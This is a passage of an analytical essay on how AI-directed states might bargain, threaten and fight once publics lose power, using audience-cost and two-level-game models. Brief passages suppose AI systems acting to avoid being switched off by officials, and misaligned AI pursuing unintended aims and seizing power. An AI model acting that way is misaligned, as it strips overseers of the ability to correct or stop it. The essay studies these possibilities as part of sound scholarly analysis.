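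Officials can also refuse to obey. When German nationalists seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, senior civil servants refused their orders, the central bank refused them money and workers went on strike. The putsch failed within days. AI would remove this check only if it could run ministries, courts and tax offices well enough for a ruler to ignore a walkout.

A state that wanted to stop depending on its public would also need accurate information. Von Knebel argues that centralised states such as the Soviet Union suffered because they could not process enough information, and that AI could correct this. But processing more data helps only if the data are accurate, and people who fear their government have good reason to lie to it.

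Finally, the government would have to stop people from organising against it, or persuade them not to. AI could read everyone's messages and write different propaganda for each citizen. Chinese censors already concentrate on posts that could set off mass protest, and AI would make that work cheaper. These methods would be much less effective if citizens had capable AI of their own, which they could use to check official claims and coordinate in secret.

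A government would be free of its public only if AI replaced all the people it relies on, including soldiers and officials. A ruler with robot soldiers but human tax officials could still fail as the Kapp Putsch did in Germany in 1920, when civil servants refused to cooperate and workers went on strike.

### AI in decisions on force today

Existing AI mostly informs leaders about war and does not replace them. In their introduction to a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller distinguish decision-support systems from automated self-defence. The latter could start a conflict without human approval, for example by responding to a cyberattack or when uncrewed submarines confront each other. In a scenario by Ashley Deeks, a contributor to the issue, a conflict between underwater vehicles escalates partly because one of them can't recognise a warning shot. Voters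 could then find themselves in a war that no human had chosen, but they could still punish the leader who had deployed the system.

The United States has already used AI to support military decisions. Contractors working with American special forces built a tool to predict Taliban attacks, and in late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to supply AI models to American defence agencies through other companies. Severini writes that the United States used Project Maven, a military planning and targeting program that included Anthropic's model Claude, in its 2026 war with Iran. *Newsweek* reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is a very large role in the fighting, but it is not evidence that AI made the decision to go to war.

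It is hard for outsiders to tell whether AI is informing a leader's judgment or replacing it. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* points out that AI affects which information leaders see first, which options look credible and how long they have to think, even if a human authorises the strike. A president who accepts 99 of 100 recommendations may have excellent advice or may have stopped checking it. One test would be to plant errors in the advice and count how many the president's staff catch.

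Competing AI systems might keep leaders involved in decisions. Erskine and Miller note that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which may each use AI differently and give the president conflicting assessments. They see this as a danger in a nuclear crisis, but it would also leave the president with a real choice, unless that choice were delegated to another AI system.

Accountability after a war depends on records. The British inquiry into the invasion of Iraq, which reported in 2016, published Tony Blair's private notes to President Bush, so the public could read what Blair had promised. Logan's *Certainty and algorithmic accountability in the decision to go to war* (2026) argues that AI does not produce the kind of documents that bureaucracies use to hold decision-makers to account. Language models are now partly an exception because they can write out reasons at length,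 but those reasons may not be what led to the recommendation.

Logan proposes using the rules of evidence from international criminal law, which let courts assign responsibility without complete records or certainty. Another contributor, Mitja Sienknecht, suggests an advisory body on AI that would help designate people to take responsibility for decisions nobody else can be blamed for. Designating someone might help a court more than voters, because the leader may escape the audience cost of a failed threat if an official accepts the blame.

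International rules on AI barely address the decision to go to war. Erskine and Miller find that negotiators have concentrated on weapons, with nuclear decisions as the main exception. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to *The Science Diplomat*, but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Rules on weapons might not cover a program that advises a cabinet to start a war.

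### Does automation make people more important?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that military AI will make armed forces depend more on people. He treats AI as a cheap way to make predictions, which are useful only with good data and judgement about what one wants. AI can forecast rain, for example, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. Businesses have succeeded with AI where they have plenty of data and clear goals. But wars are rare, enemies change their behaviour and feed false data to the other side's systems, and governments disagree internally about what they are fighting for.

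Lindsay revives an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's planned missile defence system. Parnas thought the system's software could never be reliable, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was needed for. Software usually becomes reliable when people repair it in use, but a missile attack would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, too soon for repairs. Lindsay concludes that armies using AI will need more people to collect data, fix systems and reconsider aims as a war changes.

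If Lindsay is right, a government that automated its army would still depend on people who could refuse to work, though these might be a small group of technicians and analysts rather than the general public. AI has advanced since 2023 from making predictions to planning and carrying out long tasks, so it may do more of the supporting work than he expected. Parnas's point about testing is harder to dismiss, because even a very capable system can't rehearse a war against a real enemy.

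Lindsay expects AI to be well suited to domestic censorship and surveillance, because a stable government has plenty of data on its citizens and a clear idea of what it wants from them. He calls this "great news for authoritarians". His objection is therefore stronger against the idea that AI could replace soldiers in a foreign war than against the idea that it could help keep a population under control.

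*The More Dismal Science* (Lindsay 2024) argues that AI cannot judge what is worth killing and dying for. Even if that is true, a government could leave that decision to AI.

### Who would hold power, and would the public resist?

Automation could end a state's dependence on its public without putting AI in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of a state or a top AI company would lose power unless the AI was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims they did not intend. It presents citizens' loss of economic value as a way for power to become concentrated in human hands. The result would be a dictatorship with highly capable AI systems, and it would become an AI-directed state only if the ruler began leaving decisions to them.

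AI could also give the public more influence over foreign policy, because voters would depend less on officials for information. If anyone could ask a good forecasting system how likely a war was to succeed, how many people would die and how much it would cost, a leader would find it harder to win support for a reckless one. But people would have to trust the system, and it would be much less useful if each party had its own. Better forecasts would do little to stop a leader who expected to benefit from a war even if the country lost.

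Legislatures can still act too. In December 2024 Congress adopted a policy in its annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. Parliaments can also refuse a war, as the British House of Commons did in 2013 when it voted against military action in Syria. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters who were losing their jobs might interrupt it. They would have most leverage while the government still needed their work, so their success would depend heavily on recognising the danger in time.

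### Officers, companies and allies

A state that no longer depended on its public might still depend on army officers, who could refuse to deploy its machines, and on technicians, who could switch them off. On Weeks's theory, this dependence would make the state's threats more believable only if foreigners could see that the officers and technicians were able and willing to punish it for backing down.

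Companies are the most visible candidates to replace the public as the group a state depends on. Severini argues that robotic warfare shifts power from citizens to the firms that make the machines. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Elon Musk denied Ukraine the use of his Starlink satellite network in waters near Crimea. During the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over the subscription that American drones needed, and the cost of each drone doubled. Hammond-Errey (2026), in *Architectures of AI*, treats AI as part of a larger system of data, connectivity, energy, computing power and skilled workers. Erskine and Miller endorse her argument that a few American companies hold so much power over this system that they could undermine the autonomy of states that rely on AI when deciding whether to go to war. Chatham House puts private investment in defence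 at more than $48 billion in 2025.

Governments can push back against companies that try to limit how their AI is used. Anthropic sought assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, as *The Next Web* reported, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. Anthropic's public objection did not stop the military from continuing to use Claude during the strikes on Iran.

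Severini doubts that a government could solve the problem by nationalising such a company, because its value lies in staff who might leave. This protection against nationalisation would weaken if AI took over most of their work. Companies also have no obvious reason to punish a leader for an empty threat. They might care more about their next contract, or about avoiding a war that would damage their business.

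Allied governments could withhold things that a state can't make for itself. American financial pressure stopped Britain at Suez in 1956. A state that relied on AI might be similarly dependent on imported chips, many of which come from a single Taiwanese company, TSMC. An ally that controlled the supply could restrain a war or enforce a promise. A large state that made its own chips would be much harder to influence.

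### Which constraint would weaken first

No public has lost its powers over the state because of AI, so any account of which would weaken first is a deduction. The power to withhold soldiers, labour and taxes would probably weaken first, starting with soldiers. A government can often replace soldiers with machines without changing the law, and it can truthfully say that this saves soldiers' lives. The power to withhold labour and taxes would take longer to weaken, because AI would first have to take over much of the economy.

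Voters' power to punish a broken threat or promise would probably be the next to weaken. To use it, voters need to know what the leader promised, what the government did and who was responsible, and secret advice from AI could obscure all of this. The power to refuse ratification might remain in law for much longer, but leaders can already make many agreements without a vote, and with enough automation they would need less cooperation from workers or industries to carry them out.

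Voters' power to punish leaders for a disastrous war would probably last longest. A defeat is hard to hide, and voters can be angry about it without understanding how a leader reached the decision that led to it. But elections remove leaders partly because officials, soldiers and police would stop obeying a president who lost the vote and refused to leave. If machines replaced those people and would keep obeying, voters could lose this power suddenly.

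## What the models predict when the public is removed

The models of two-level games and audience costs all include people at home who can refuse an agreement or punish a leader. Setting that power to zero and holding everything else constant gives a first idea of how an AI-directed state would bargain and fight. The results are deductions, and the numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Most of the results would apply equally to a human dictator whom nobody could remove. Any difference that AI makes would have to come from the AI systems' goals and rivals' beliefs about those systems.

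### Easier agreements on worse terms

In the earlier example, A's public would ratify any number from 30 up and B's any number up to 70, so an even split gave 50. If A's public loses its say, the only limit on A's side is the lowest number its government would accept. If that number is 10, any deal from 10 to 70 is possible, and an even split gives 40. Agreement is easier, but A gets 10 points less because its government can no longer say that people at home would reject a low offer.

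A does worse partly because B still has a public. If B's public also lost its say and B's government would go as high as 90, the range would be 10 to 90 and the split would return to 50. This fits Tarar's finding that a tightly constrained negotiator gains at the expense of a loosely constrained one. An AI-directed state would therefore tend to get worse terms from a democracy than from another AI-directed state, though incomplete information could reverse this.

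Removing the public can also make an agreement possible. When A's public insisted on at least 75, no number satisfied both countries, but without that public they could settle on 40. Moura's dissertation on bargaining between an elected government and a foreign power also found that audience costs alone can leave no deal both sides would accept. In the model from *In the Shadow of Elections*, elections can make a hawkish leader reject a good deal, and an AI-directed state would have no elections.

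Removing the public doesn't change the range of possible deals if the government is more demanding than its public, as Woodrow Wilson was over the Versailles treaty. If A's government would refuse anything below 50, the possible deals run from 50 to 70 whether or not the public has a say. An AI system with rigid aims could be just as demanding.

Involuntary defection would mostly end, because no legislature could reject an agreement that the government wanted to keep, although technicians or suppliers might still obstruct it. Deliberate defection would remain, and might become more common if the public had previously punished it. Suppose a democratic leader is 90% likely to want to keep a promise and, if so, 80% likely to be able to. The promise is then 72% reliable. An AI-directed state that could always keep its promises would be more reliable only if it was more than 72% likely to want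 to.

Some bargains would no longer be possible. Putnam's explanation of the Bonn summit would not apply to a state with no domestic factions for foreigners to strengthen. Other governments would have to persuade the AI systems directly, or find allies among whatever officials and companies still had influence over them.

### Threats that nobody will punish

The effect on threats is less obvious. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who holds something that a challenger may try to seize. The defender can make a public threat beforehand. If the challenger attacks, the defender either fights or gives up the prize, and giving it up after a threat brings an audience cost. Only the defender knows whether it is resolute, meaning it would fight even without that cost, or irresolute. Some challengers want the prize so badly that they would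 attack even if certain of a fight.

Suppose that the defender is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute and that an irresolute defender values the prize at 1. A defender known to be resolute would deter 80% of challengers, and one with even odds of being resolute would deter 50%.

With no audience cost, an irresolute defender makes the same threats as a resolute one, so challengers learn nothing from the threats. Half of the challengers attack, and half of those attacks meet a resolute defender, so the chance of war is 25%.

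Now suppose the public can impose a cost of up to 2. If threats deterred 80% of challengers, a bluff would still be worth 0.4 on average (an 80% chance of keeping a prize worth 1, and a 20% chance of losing 2). Irresolute defenders therefore sometimes bluff. Their bluffs make threats less believable, until threats deter only two-thirds of challengers and a bluff is worth nothing on average. One-third of challengers still attack a defender who makes a threat, and half of all defenders are resolute, so the chance of war is about 17%.

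If the cost can reach 4, the expected payoff of a bluff is zero even with 80% of challengers deterred, so only resolute defenders make threats. The chance of war falls to 10%, because war then happens only when a resolute defender meets one of the 20% of challengers who cannot be deterred.

This last result holds only if war would be very bad for an irresolute defender, worse than −4 in this example. Suppose war would be only −3. An audience cost above 3 then makes retreat worse than fighting, so an irresolute defender who has made a threat will fight if attacked. It still makes the threat, because an 80% chance of keeping the prize outweighs a 20% chance of a war it doesn't want. Every defender now fights if attacked, and one in five challengers attacks, so the chance of war is 20%.

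The table adds a second case, in which only 20% of defenders are resolute and a defender whose resolve is unknown deters only 20% of challengers.

| Audience cost | Chance of war if half of defenders are resolute | Chance of war if a fifth are resolute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% |
| At most 2 | 17% | 7% |
| High enough to stop bluffing | 10% | 4% |
| High enough to lock in irresolute defenders | 20% | 20% |

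An AI-directed state with no other audience would be in the top row. If its public used to stop it from bluffing, losing that public makes war more likely in both columns. If its public used to lock it into its threats, the chance of war rises from 20% to 25% when half of defenders are resolute, but falls from 20% to 16% when only a fifth are.

Removing the audience cost can raise or lower the risk of war because an audience cost has two effects. It makes threats more informative, which prevents attacks by challengers who would have given way to a resolute defender. It can also force irresolute defenders into wars they would otherwise have avoided by retreating. When resolve is rare, most locked-in defenders are irresolute, so removing the audience cost prevents many wars.

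Attacks could become more common even as wars become rarer. When a fifth of defenders are resolute and nobody faces an audience cost, 80% of challengers attack. Of all challengers, 16% meet resistance and 64% take the prize without a fight. With lock-in, only 20% attack, and none takes the prize without a fight. An AI-directed state could therefore fight less often but lose far more to its rivals.

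A small audience cost makes no difference to the risk of war in this model. If half of defenders are resolute, any audience cost of up to 1 leaves the chance of war at 25%, because bluffing is worthwhile even when threats deter only half of challengers. The public then punishes leaders for failed bluffs but doesn't stop them from bluffing. If real audience costs are usually small, as archival evidence suggests, removing the public might hardly affect deterrence.

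Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, instead estimated that audience costs can be large enough to make war preferable to concessions, especially for leaders of highly democratic states. If so, lock-in is a real danger, and a state that lost its public would escape it. But Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco point out that these estimates come from disputes between the world wars and assume that audience costs change linearly with a country's democracy score.

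### A waiting contest with one audience missing

In the earlier example of Fearon's war of attrition, North's audience cost rose by 1 point a day and South's by half a point, and 12.5% of crises ended in war. Suppose South's public loses most of its power, so that South's audience cost rises by only 0.05 points a day. South then gives up at the start of about 81% of crises, up from 25%, and the chance of war falls to about 4%. As South's audience cost approaches zero, South gives up at the start of nearly every crisis and war almost disappears.

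This differs from the 25% in the top row of the table because the two models make different assumptions about what a leader would do without an audience. In Fearon's model, war is always worse than giving up the prize, so a leader whom nobody will punish has no reason to fight. The model of Sawada and colleagues includes resolute defenders who would fight anyway. Whether an AI-directed state would be safer to confront therefore depends on whether its AI systems would ever prefer war to a concession without domestic pressure.

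If both countries lost nine-tenths of their audience costs, the chance of war would stay at 12.5%, but the deadline would move from day 10 to day 100. Two AI-directed states with only a little accountability left might therefore have longer crises that were just as likely to end in war, unless the extra time helped them find a settlement that Fearon's model leaves out.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates from real disputes imply that if a country's audience costs fell slightly, it would usually start fewer disputes, but its opponents would start more and peace would become less common overall. Raising either country's costs made both countries more peaceful in 38% of the pairs they studied and more aggressive in 8%, and had mixed effects in the remaining 54%.

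Removing an audience completely is a much larger change than the one they calculated. The closest cases in their data are strongly autocratic states with no institutions for removing the executive, and these states had the lowest estimated audience costs.

### Wars of choice

A government can also start a crisis to get more than it has, and Ashworth and Ramsay's model covers this case. In the earlier example, a country had 40% of a resource. War was as bad for its citizens as losing 10% of the resource, and half as bad for their leader. Under the citizens' best rule, the chance of war was 30%.

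Now suppose that nothing the leader does affects their chance of staying in office. Starting a crisis and then settling no longer brings a penalty, so even a leader with poor military prospects will start one if the rival offers more than the country already has. The rival knows this and offers only 40%. The same feature appears in an example in Ashworth and Ramsay's 2019 draft, where the leader suffers as much from war as the citizens do. In the present example, the leader rejects 40% whenever the chance of winning is above 45%, so the chance of war rises to 55%.

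How much worse things get depends on how much weight the decision-maker gives to the citizens' suffering. The table shows the chance of war for the two costs of war used earlier. The three lower rows are deductions from the same model.

| Who or what restrains the decision-maker | War is as bad as losing 10% of the resource | War is as bad as losing 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens with the best rule for rewards and punishments | 30% | 0% |
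| Nobody, but the decision-maker gives full weight to citizens' suffering | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody, and the decision-maker gives it half weight | 55% | 25% |
| Nobody, and the decision-maker ignores it | 60% | 50% |

When war would do great harm, a decision-maker who fully shares the citizens' dislike of it avoids war as reliably as an accountable leader does. When war would do fairly little harm, concern for the citizens reduces the chance of war only from 60% to 50%, while accountability reduces it to 30%. Accountability does better because the penalty for settling keeps leaders with poor military prospects from starting crises, so the rival offers 60% of the resource instead of 40%. An AI system could care just as much about its people and still get worse offers, because rivals would expect it to start crises with weaker military prospects.

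Liu reaches a related conclusion about when two countries can be certain of avoiding war. A settlement has to satisfy the most confident leader that each country might have. Suppose each of these leaders expects a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, and war would do harm worth 0.20 of the prize to a citizen but only 0.05 to the leader. Citizens would accept any share above 0.40, while the leader would need 0.55. The two countries' demands add up to 0.80 if citizens decide in both, so a division can satisfy them, but to 1.10 if leaders decide in both, so no division can rule out war.

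If only one of the two countries is AI-directed, and its AI systems give the costs of war as little weight as that leader does, the demands add up to 0.95, so a peaceful settlement is still possible, but only barely. Liu's condition depends on how much of the cost of war the people or systems in charge take into account, and does not include audience costs.

In selectorate theory, dictators take more chances than democratic leaders but have to hold back money for their supporters. If AI systems kept control without needing to pay anyone, they could put everything into a war, as democratic leaders do, and would not lose office if defeated. By this reasoning, an AI-directed state could be a more dangerous opponent than a personalist dictatorship.

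### Wars that accountability helps to cause

These comparisons assume, as Ashworth and Ramsay do, that citizens choose the rule that serves them best, but real voters may reward leaders for the wrong things. Suppose a warlike public keeps in office 80% of leaders who stay out of a crisis, 50% of those who settle and all of those who fight. With the less damaging war in the example above, a leader would start a war whenever the chance of winning was above 25%, so the chance of war would be 75%. Removing that public would reduce the chance of war to 55%.

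Belligerence costs vary in the same way. The seven-country surveys of 2023 suggest that a German or Israeli government that stopped answering to its public would lose a reason for restraint, while a Nigerian or Indian government would lose a reason to go to war.

A leader in danger of removal may also gamble for resurrection by starting a war. A ruler who is certain to stay in power gains nothing from such a gamble. General Galtieri might not have invaded the Falklands if nobody had been able to remove him. AI rule would remove this motive for war only if the systems were secure in power. If officials could still switch them off, and the systems were trying to prevent that, the systems might have a motive much like Galtieri's.

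Losing accountability would therefore be most likely to prevent wars in countries where the public was warlike, or where leaders started wars to save themselves. It would also prevent some wars in which a leader had made a public threat and could not back down. A country can reduce these causes of war without shutting out its public. For example, a leader can make a vaguer threat, or give voters a good reason for backing down.

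### Rivals with less to go on

In Schultz's theory, an opposition party helps rivals tell a serious threat from a bluff. Suppose half of the governments that make a threat would fight and the other half are bluffing, and the opposition supports 80% of the serious threats but only 20% of the bluffs. Without an opposition, a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will fight. With one, the rival thinks there is an 80% chance if the opposition supports the threat and a 20% chance if it dissents.

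Suppose the rival gives way only if it thinks a fight is at least 60% likely. Without an opposition, the rival resists every threat, and half of those confrontations end in war. With an opposition, it resists only when the opposition dissents, and 10% of confrontations end in war because the opposition sometimes dissents even when the government is resolute.

A more timid rival, one that gives way whenever a fight is at least 40% likely, never resists a government without an opposition, so there is no war. If an opposition can encourage the rival to resist, the risk of war is again 10%. Nasser responded to British dissent in 1956 in much this way. But if rivals never resisted, an AI-directed state could get whatever it demanded by bluffing, and rivals who noticed this would have good reason to stop giving way.

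The opposition also informs people at home. A government without critics may overestimate its chances of winning, as personalist dictators seem to do, and rivals may then be right to doubt its judgement as well as its honesty. Several AI systems with different data could provide some internal criticism, but rivals could learn from the systems' disagreements only if those were visible from outside.

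### Could an AI system's goals replace the public?

All of these deductions assume that nothing replaces the public. This assumption may be wrong, because an AI system's goals could include the welfare of the people it governs or its own reputation abroad. The two goals would have different effects.

Concern for people's welfare mainly increases restraint. In Ashworth and Ramsay's model, it removes the risk of war when war would be terrible and reduces it a little when war would do little harm. It does not make threats more believable, and could make them less so. If a system's reluctance to risk lives led rivals to think it only 20% likely to be resolute, instead of 50%, the chance of war in the first table's top row would fall from 25% to 16%, but the share of challengers who attacked would rise from 50% to 80%. A humane system might have to concede a lot to avoid war.

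An AI running a state would also need to know what its people wanted. Voters don't have to explain their preferences in full, because they can remove a government whose results they dislike. An AI that only estimated their welfare could be wrong for years with nobody able to correct it. Its developers might also have given it a different idea of welfare from the one the public held.

An AI system's concern for its reputation could do more to make its threats credible. Sawada and colleagues treat a reputation staked in public as one source of the cost of backing down. A system that would lose something worth 2 to it if rivals caught it bluffing would be in the table's second row, even if its public were powerless. The same concern could discourage it from breaking promises. But a reputation is useful only if the system expects to need other governments' trust in future dealings. Concern for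 reputation would restrain a state less if the state expected to become strong enough to do without that trust.

Rivals would also have to know that the system had this concern. An AI-directed state would claim that it hated being caught bluffing, whether or not this was true. If rivals ignored the claim, half of them would still attack, and the chance of war would be 25%, as it is without an audience cost.

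The most dangerous combination is a firm commitment and rivals who don't believe it. Suppose developers have trained a system to carry out every threat it makes, but its rivals assume that it would back down half of the time. Half of them attack, and every attack leads to war, so the chance of war is 50%, twice what it would be if the system could back down. A system that correctly estimated its rivals' doubts might not make the threat, but one that misjudged them would end up in wars that neither side expected.

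Foreign governments can observe a public, wise or not, more easily than they can observe the goals of an AI system. They can watch elections, read newspapers and see leaders lose office, even if they often misread what they see. A government run by an AI system would also have a strong incentive to misdescribe the system's goals.

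## Other ways to make threats and promises believable

An AI-directed state would need rivals to believe its threats and promises even if they could not see its goals and no public could punish it for breaking its word. Researchers have suggested several substitutes for public punishment, including automatic weapons, binding rules about how to signal, and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. To work as well, a substitute has to be visible to rivals, hard for the state to change in secret, and able to hold when the state would gain most from breaking it. This section's claims about AI-directed states are deductions.

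### Handing the threat to a machine

Reiter writes that giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment is perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. A president who has threatened a nuclear strike has strong reasons not to order it, because the other side would strike back. Rivals know this and may ignore the threat. A computer with a fixed instruction to launch would do so even if the other side would retaliate.

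Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether people find a threat more believable when an AI system would carry it out automatically. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. About half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. The rest read that an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack.

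Respondents thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20% compared with 10.9%). Even so, more than 40% of each group supported crossing it.

The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say, since a real system might include an override. People again found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the red line, but that difference could have been due to chance.

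In the third study, 117 members of the British Parliament read both versions. They were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they did not find it more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that on average they saw a 38.5% chance of nuclear use if Putin kept control and a 39.1% chance if a computer did. They put it at 34.3% after a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, so an explicit nuclear threat changed their estimates more than automation did.

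Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". They suggest the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation helped Russia partly by giving British leaders a good excuse to retreat, which would reduce their audience costs.

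The experiments also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's orders, but a real rival would have to confirm such orders itself. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not reach the leadership, it would give an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

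A state could demonstrate its system to make the claim more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest announcing it publicly to create audience costs, but this would not help a state without an audience. Whatever the state announced, it would have a strong incentive to keep a hidden override, because rivals might still give way and the state would not have to risk a nuclear war.

Without an override, nobody could stop the machine from carrying out the threat by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system might have launched. If such a system had a 1% chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be 26%. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not a reason to build such a system. In their first study, the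 public thought an accidental launch was over 13 points more likely with automation, though the politicians saw no clear difference.

Rivals might also be less forgiving of an accident caused by an AI. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research in which national security experts were more willing to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error. They seemed to want to punish the rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision.

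Putting AI in charge of a state would not automatically make the state's threats believable in this way. A capable AI system that weighed the consequences might refuse to start a pointless nuclear war, just as a president might. To gain the advantage of automation, the AI would have to hand the decision to a much more rigid system and convince rivals that it could not take the decision back.

### Deciding in advance how to signal

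Sawada and colleagues propose a less dangerous commitment that leaves the state free to back down. Before it knows how much it will care about a future dispute, the state adopts a rule that links its resolve to a visible action. The rule might require a military exercise if the state turns out to be resolute and forbid one otherwise.

If a rule stops irresolute defenders from copying an exercise, a resolute defender can convince challengers with an inexpensive one. In the earlier example, an irresolute defender valued the prize at 1, and a defender known to be resolute deterred 80% of challengers. Without the rule, an irresolute defender would spend up to 0.8 to look resolute, so a resolute one has to spend that much to be convincing. With the rule, an exercise costing only 0.01 is enough, provided it is large enough for challengers to notice.

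The rule can reverse the usual meaning of an exercise. Suppose the defender expects to be resolute 80% of the time. It can save money by holding the exercise only when it is irresolute, since it expects to be irresolute less often. Challengers who know the rule would take the absence of an exercise as a sign that the defender will fight.

In the model, a state does better with audience costs than with such a rule if it can make those costs large enough to stop bluffing, and otherwise it always does better with the rule. The proposal might therefore suit an AI-directed state with no domestic audience, if something else could enforce the rule.

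Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws or automated algorithms to make threats and promises believable, and point out that governments already link military alerts to levels of threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara advised against lowering the alert level that day because the Soviets would notice at once. He also wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up so many spare parts. American officials could choose the alert level, but the proposal requires officials to give up that choice.

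An irresolute state would have a strong reason to break the rule, because following it would reveal that the state won't fight, and in the example every challenger would then attack. Secretly changing the rule would give the state an 80% chance of keeping the prize by holding a cheap exercise. If challengers thought there was a one-in-four chance that an irresolute defender had changed the rule, an exercise would raise their estimate that the defender was resolute from 50% to 80%, rather than to 100%. Sawada and colleagues leave the possibility of altering the plan to future research.

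A law would bind the government only if officials followed it against the government's wishes, and an AI-directed state might have no such officials. An algorithm would have to measure the resolve of the AI systems in charge, and those systems might be able to change both the measurement and the algorithm.

### Weapons that put nobody at risk

States have often shown resolve by putting soldiers in danger. A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion, but an attacker would have to kill its soldiers, and their deaths would make it hard for their country to stay out of the war. The American garrison in West Berlin served as one during the Cold War.

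*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager 2019) argues that machines cannot easily replace such forces in a dispute between equals. Autonomous weapons are cheap to send and risk none of their operators' lives, so a state with little resolve can send them too. Losing them would also put less pressure on a government to fight, as Lin-Greenberg's war games suggested.

But these weapons can also make a threat more believable by reducing a state's losses in war. Suppose a strong state has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 10, an average gain of 9. If fighting with human soldiers would bring losses worth 12, it would rather back down. If machines cut those losses to 3, it would rather fight, and the weaker state would have good reason to believe its threat. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that cheap autonomous weapons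 can make threats more credible without a large mobilisation, though they also create new ways for a conflict to escalate unintentionally.

Against an equal, the same state might have only a 50% chance of winning, worth 5 on average. The rival could still bomb its cities, so machines might reduce the harm it suffers in a war only from 12 to 10. That is more than it expects to gain, so it would still prefer to back down, and sending a few drones would not convince the rival that it would fight. Sterbenz and Trager expect states facing strong rivals to keep using expensive preparations and tripwires.

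An AI-directed state could station human soldiers on a border too, but their deaths would put much less pressure on a government that did not answer to its public. To send a similar signal, the state would have to risk something that mattered to its AI systems, such as scarce computing hardware. Even that might show only that the state was willing to accept a loss, because losing the hardware would not necessarily give it a new reason to fight.

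### Promising not to use overwhelming power

Threats can be believable because fighting is sometimes worthwhile. A promise of restraint is harder to believe if the state making it expects to become strong enough to break it safely. Patell and Guest (2026) consider this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If American AI seemed likely to give the United States overwhelming power, rivals might attack first to protect their survival. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these rivals that it would leave them alone, though they are not sure that AI will ever provide such power.

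A promise by the United States not to dominate other countries may be hard to believe for two reasons. One is a shift in power, because a penalty that would deter the United States now might seem trivial once it was much stronger. The other is a shift in type, a change in what a government wants. A peaceful president may leave office, or may find domination more tempting once it becomes possible.

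In 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described four kinds of costly signal that governments and companies could use in AI policy. Besides tying hands and sinking costs, they can take on instalment costs, such as years of paying for checks on AI systems. They can also take on reducible costs, which they incur at the start but can partly recover later through their own actions. One example is making AI models easier to interpret.

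Sinking costs is a poor way to reassure rivals. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding being attacked early, because it plans to dominate its rivals later. An aggressive government would therefore accept at least as high a cost to look peaceful. Instalment costs have the same weakness, since a government incurs them whether or not it keeps its promise.

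Tying hands works only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain. If domination were worth 100 to an aggressive government and voters imposed a penalty of 20, the government would still gain 80 by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if the country benefited. However, they cite a survey experiment by Makito Takei in which audience costs made assurances more credible. Foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that had become far stronger than they were.

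If Patell and Guest are right about voters, even an accountable government would struggle to make this promise believable, so an AI-directed state would lose little credibility on it by no longer answering to a public.

They do think legislatures could help, for example if Congress had more control over the decision to attack. But such a law could easily fail to cover new weapons. In a bill proposed in 2014, the definition of a significant armed conflict covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over much sooner.

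A reducible cost could work without voters or a legislature. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. However, the chips would have to be worth more than the gain from domination, and a powerful enough state might disable the host before the host could act.

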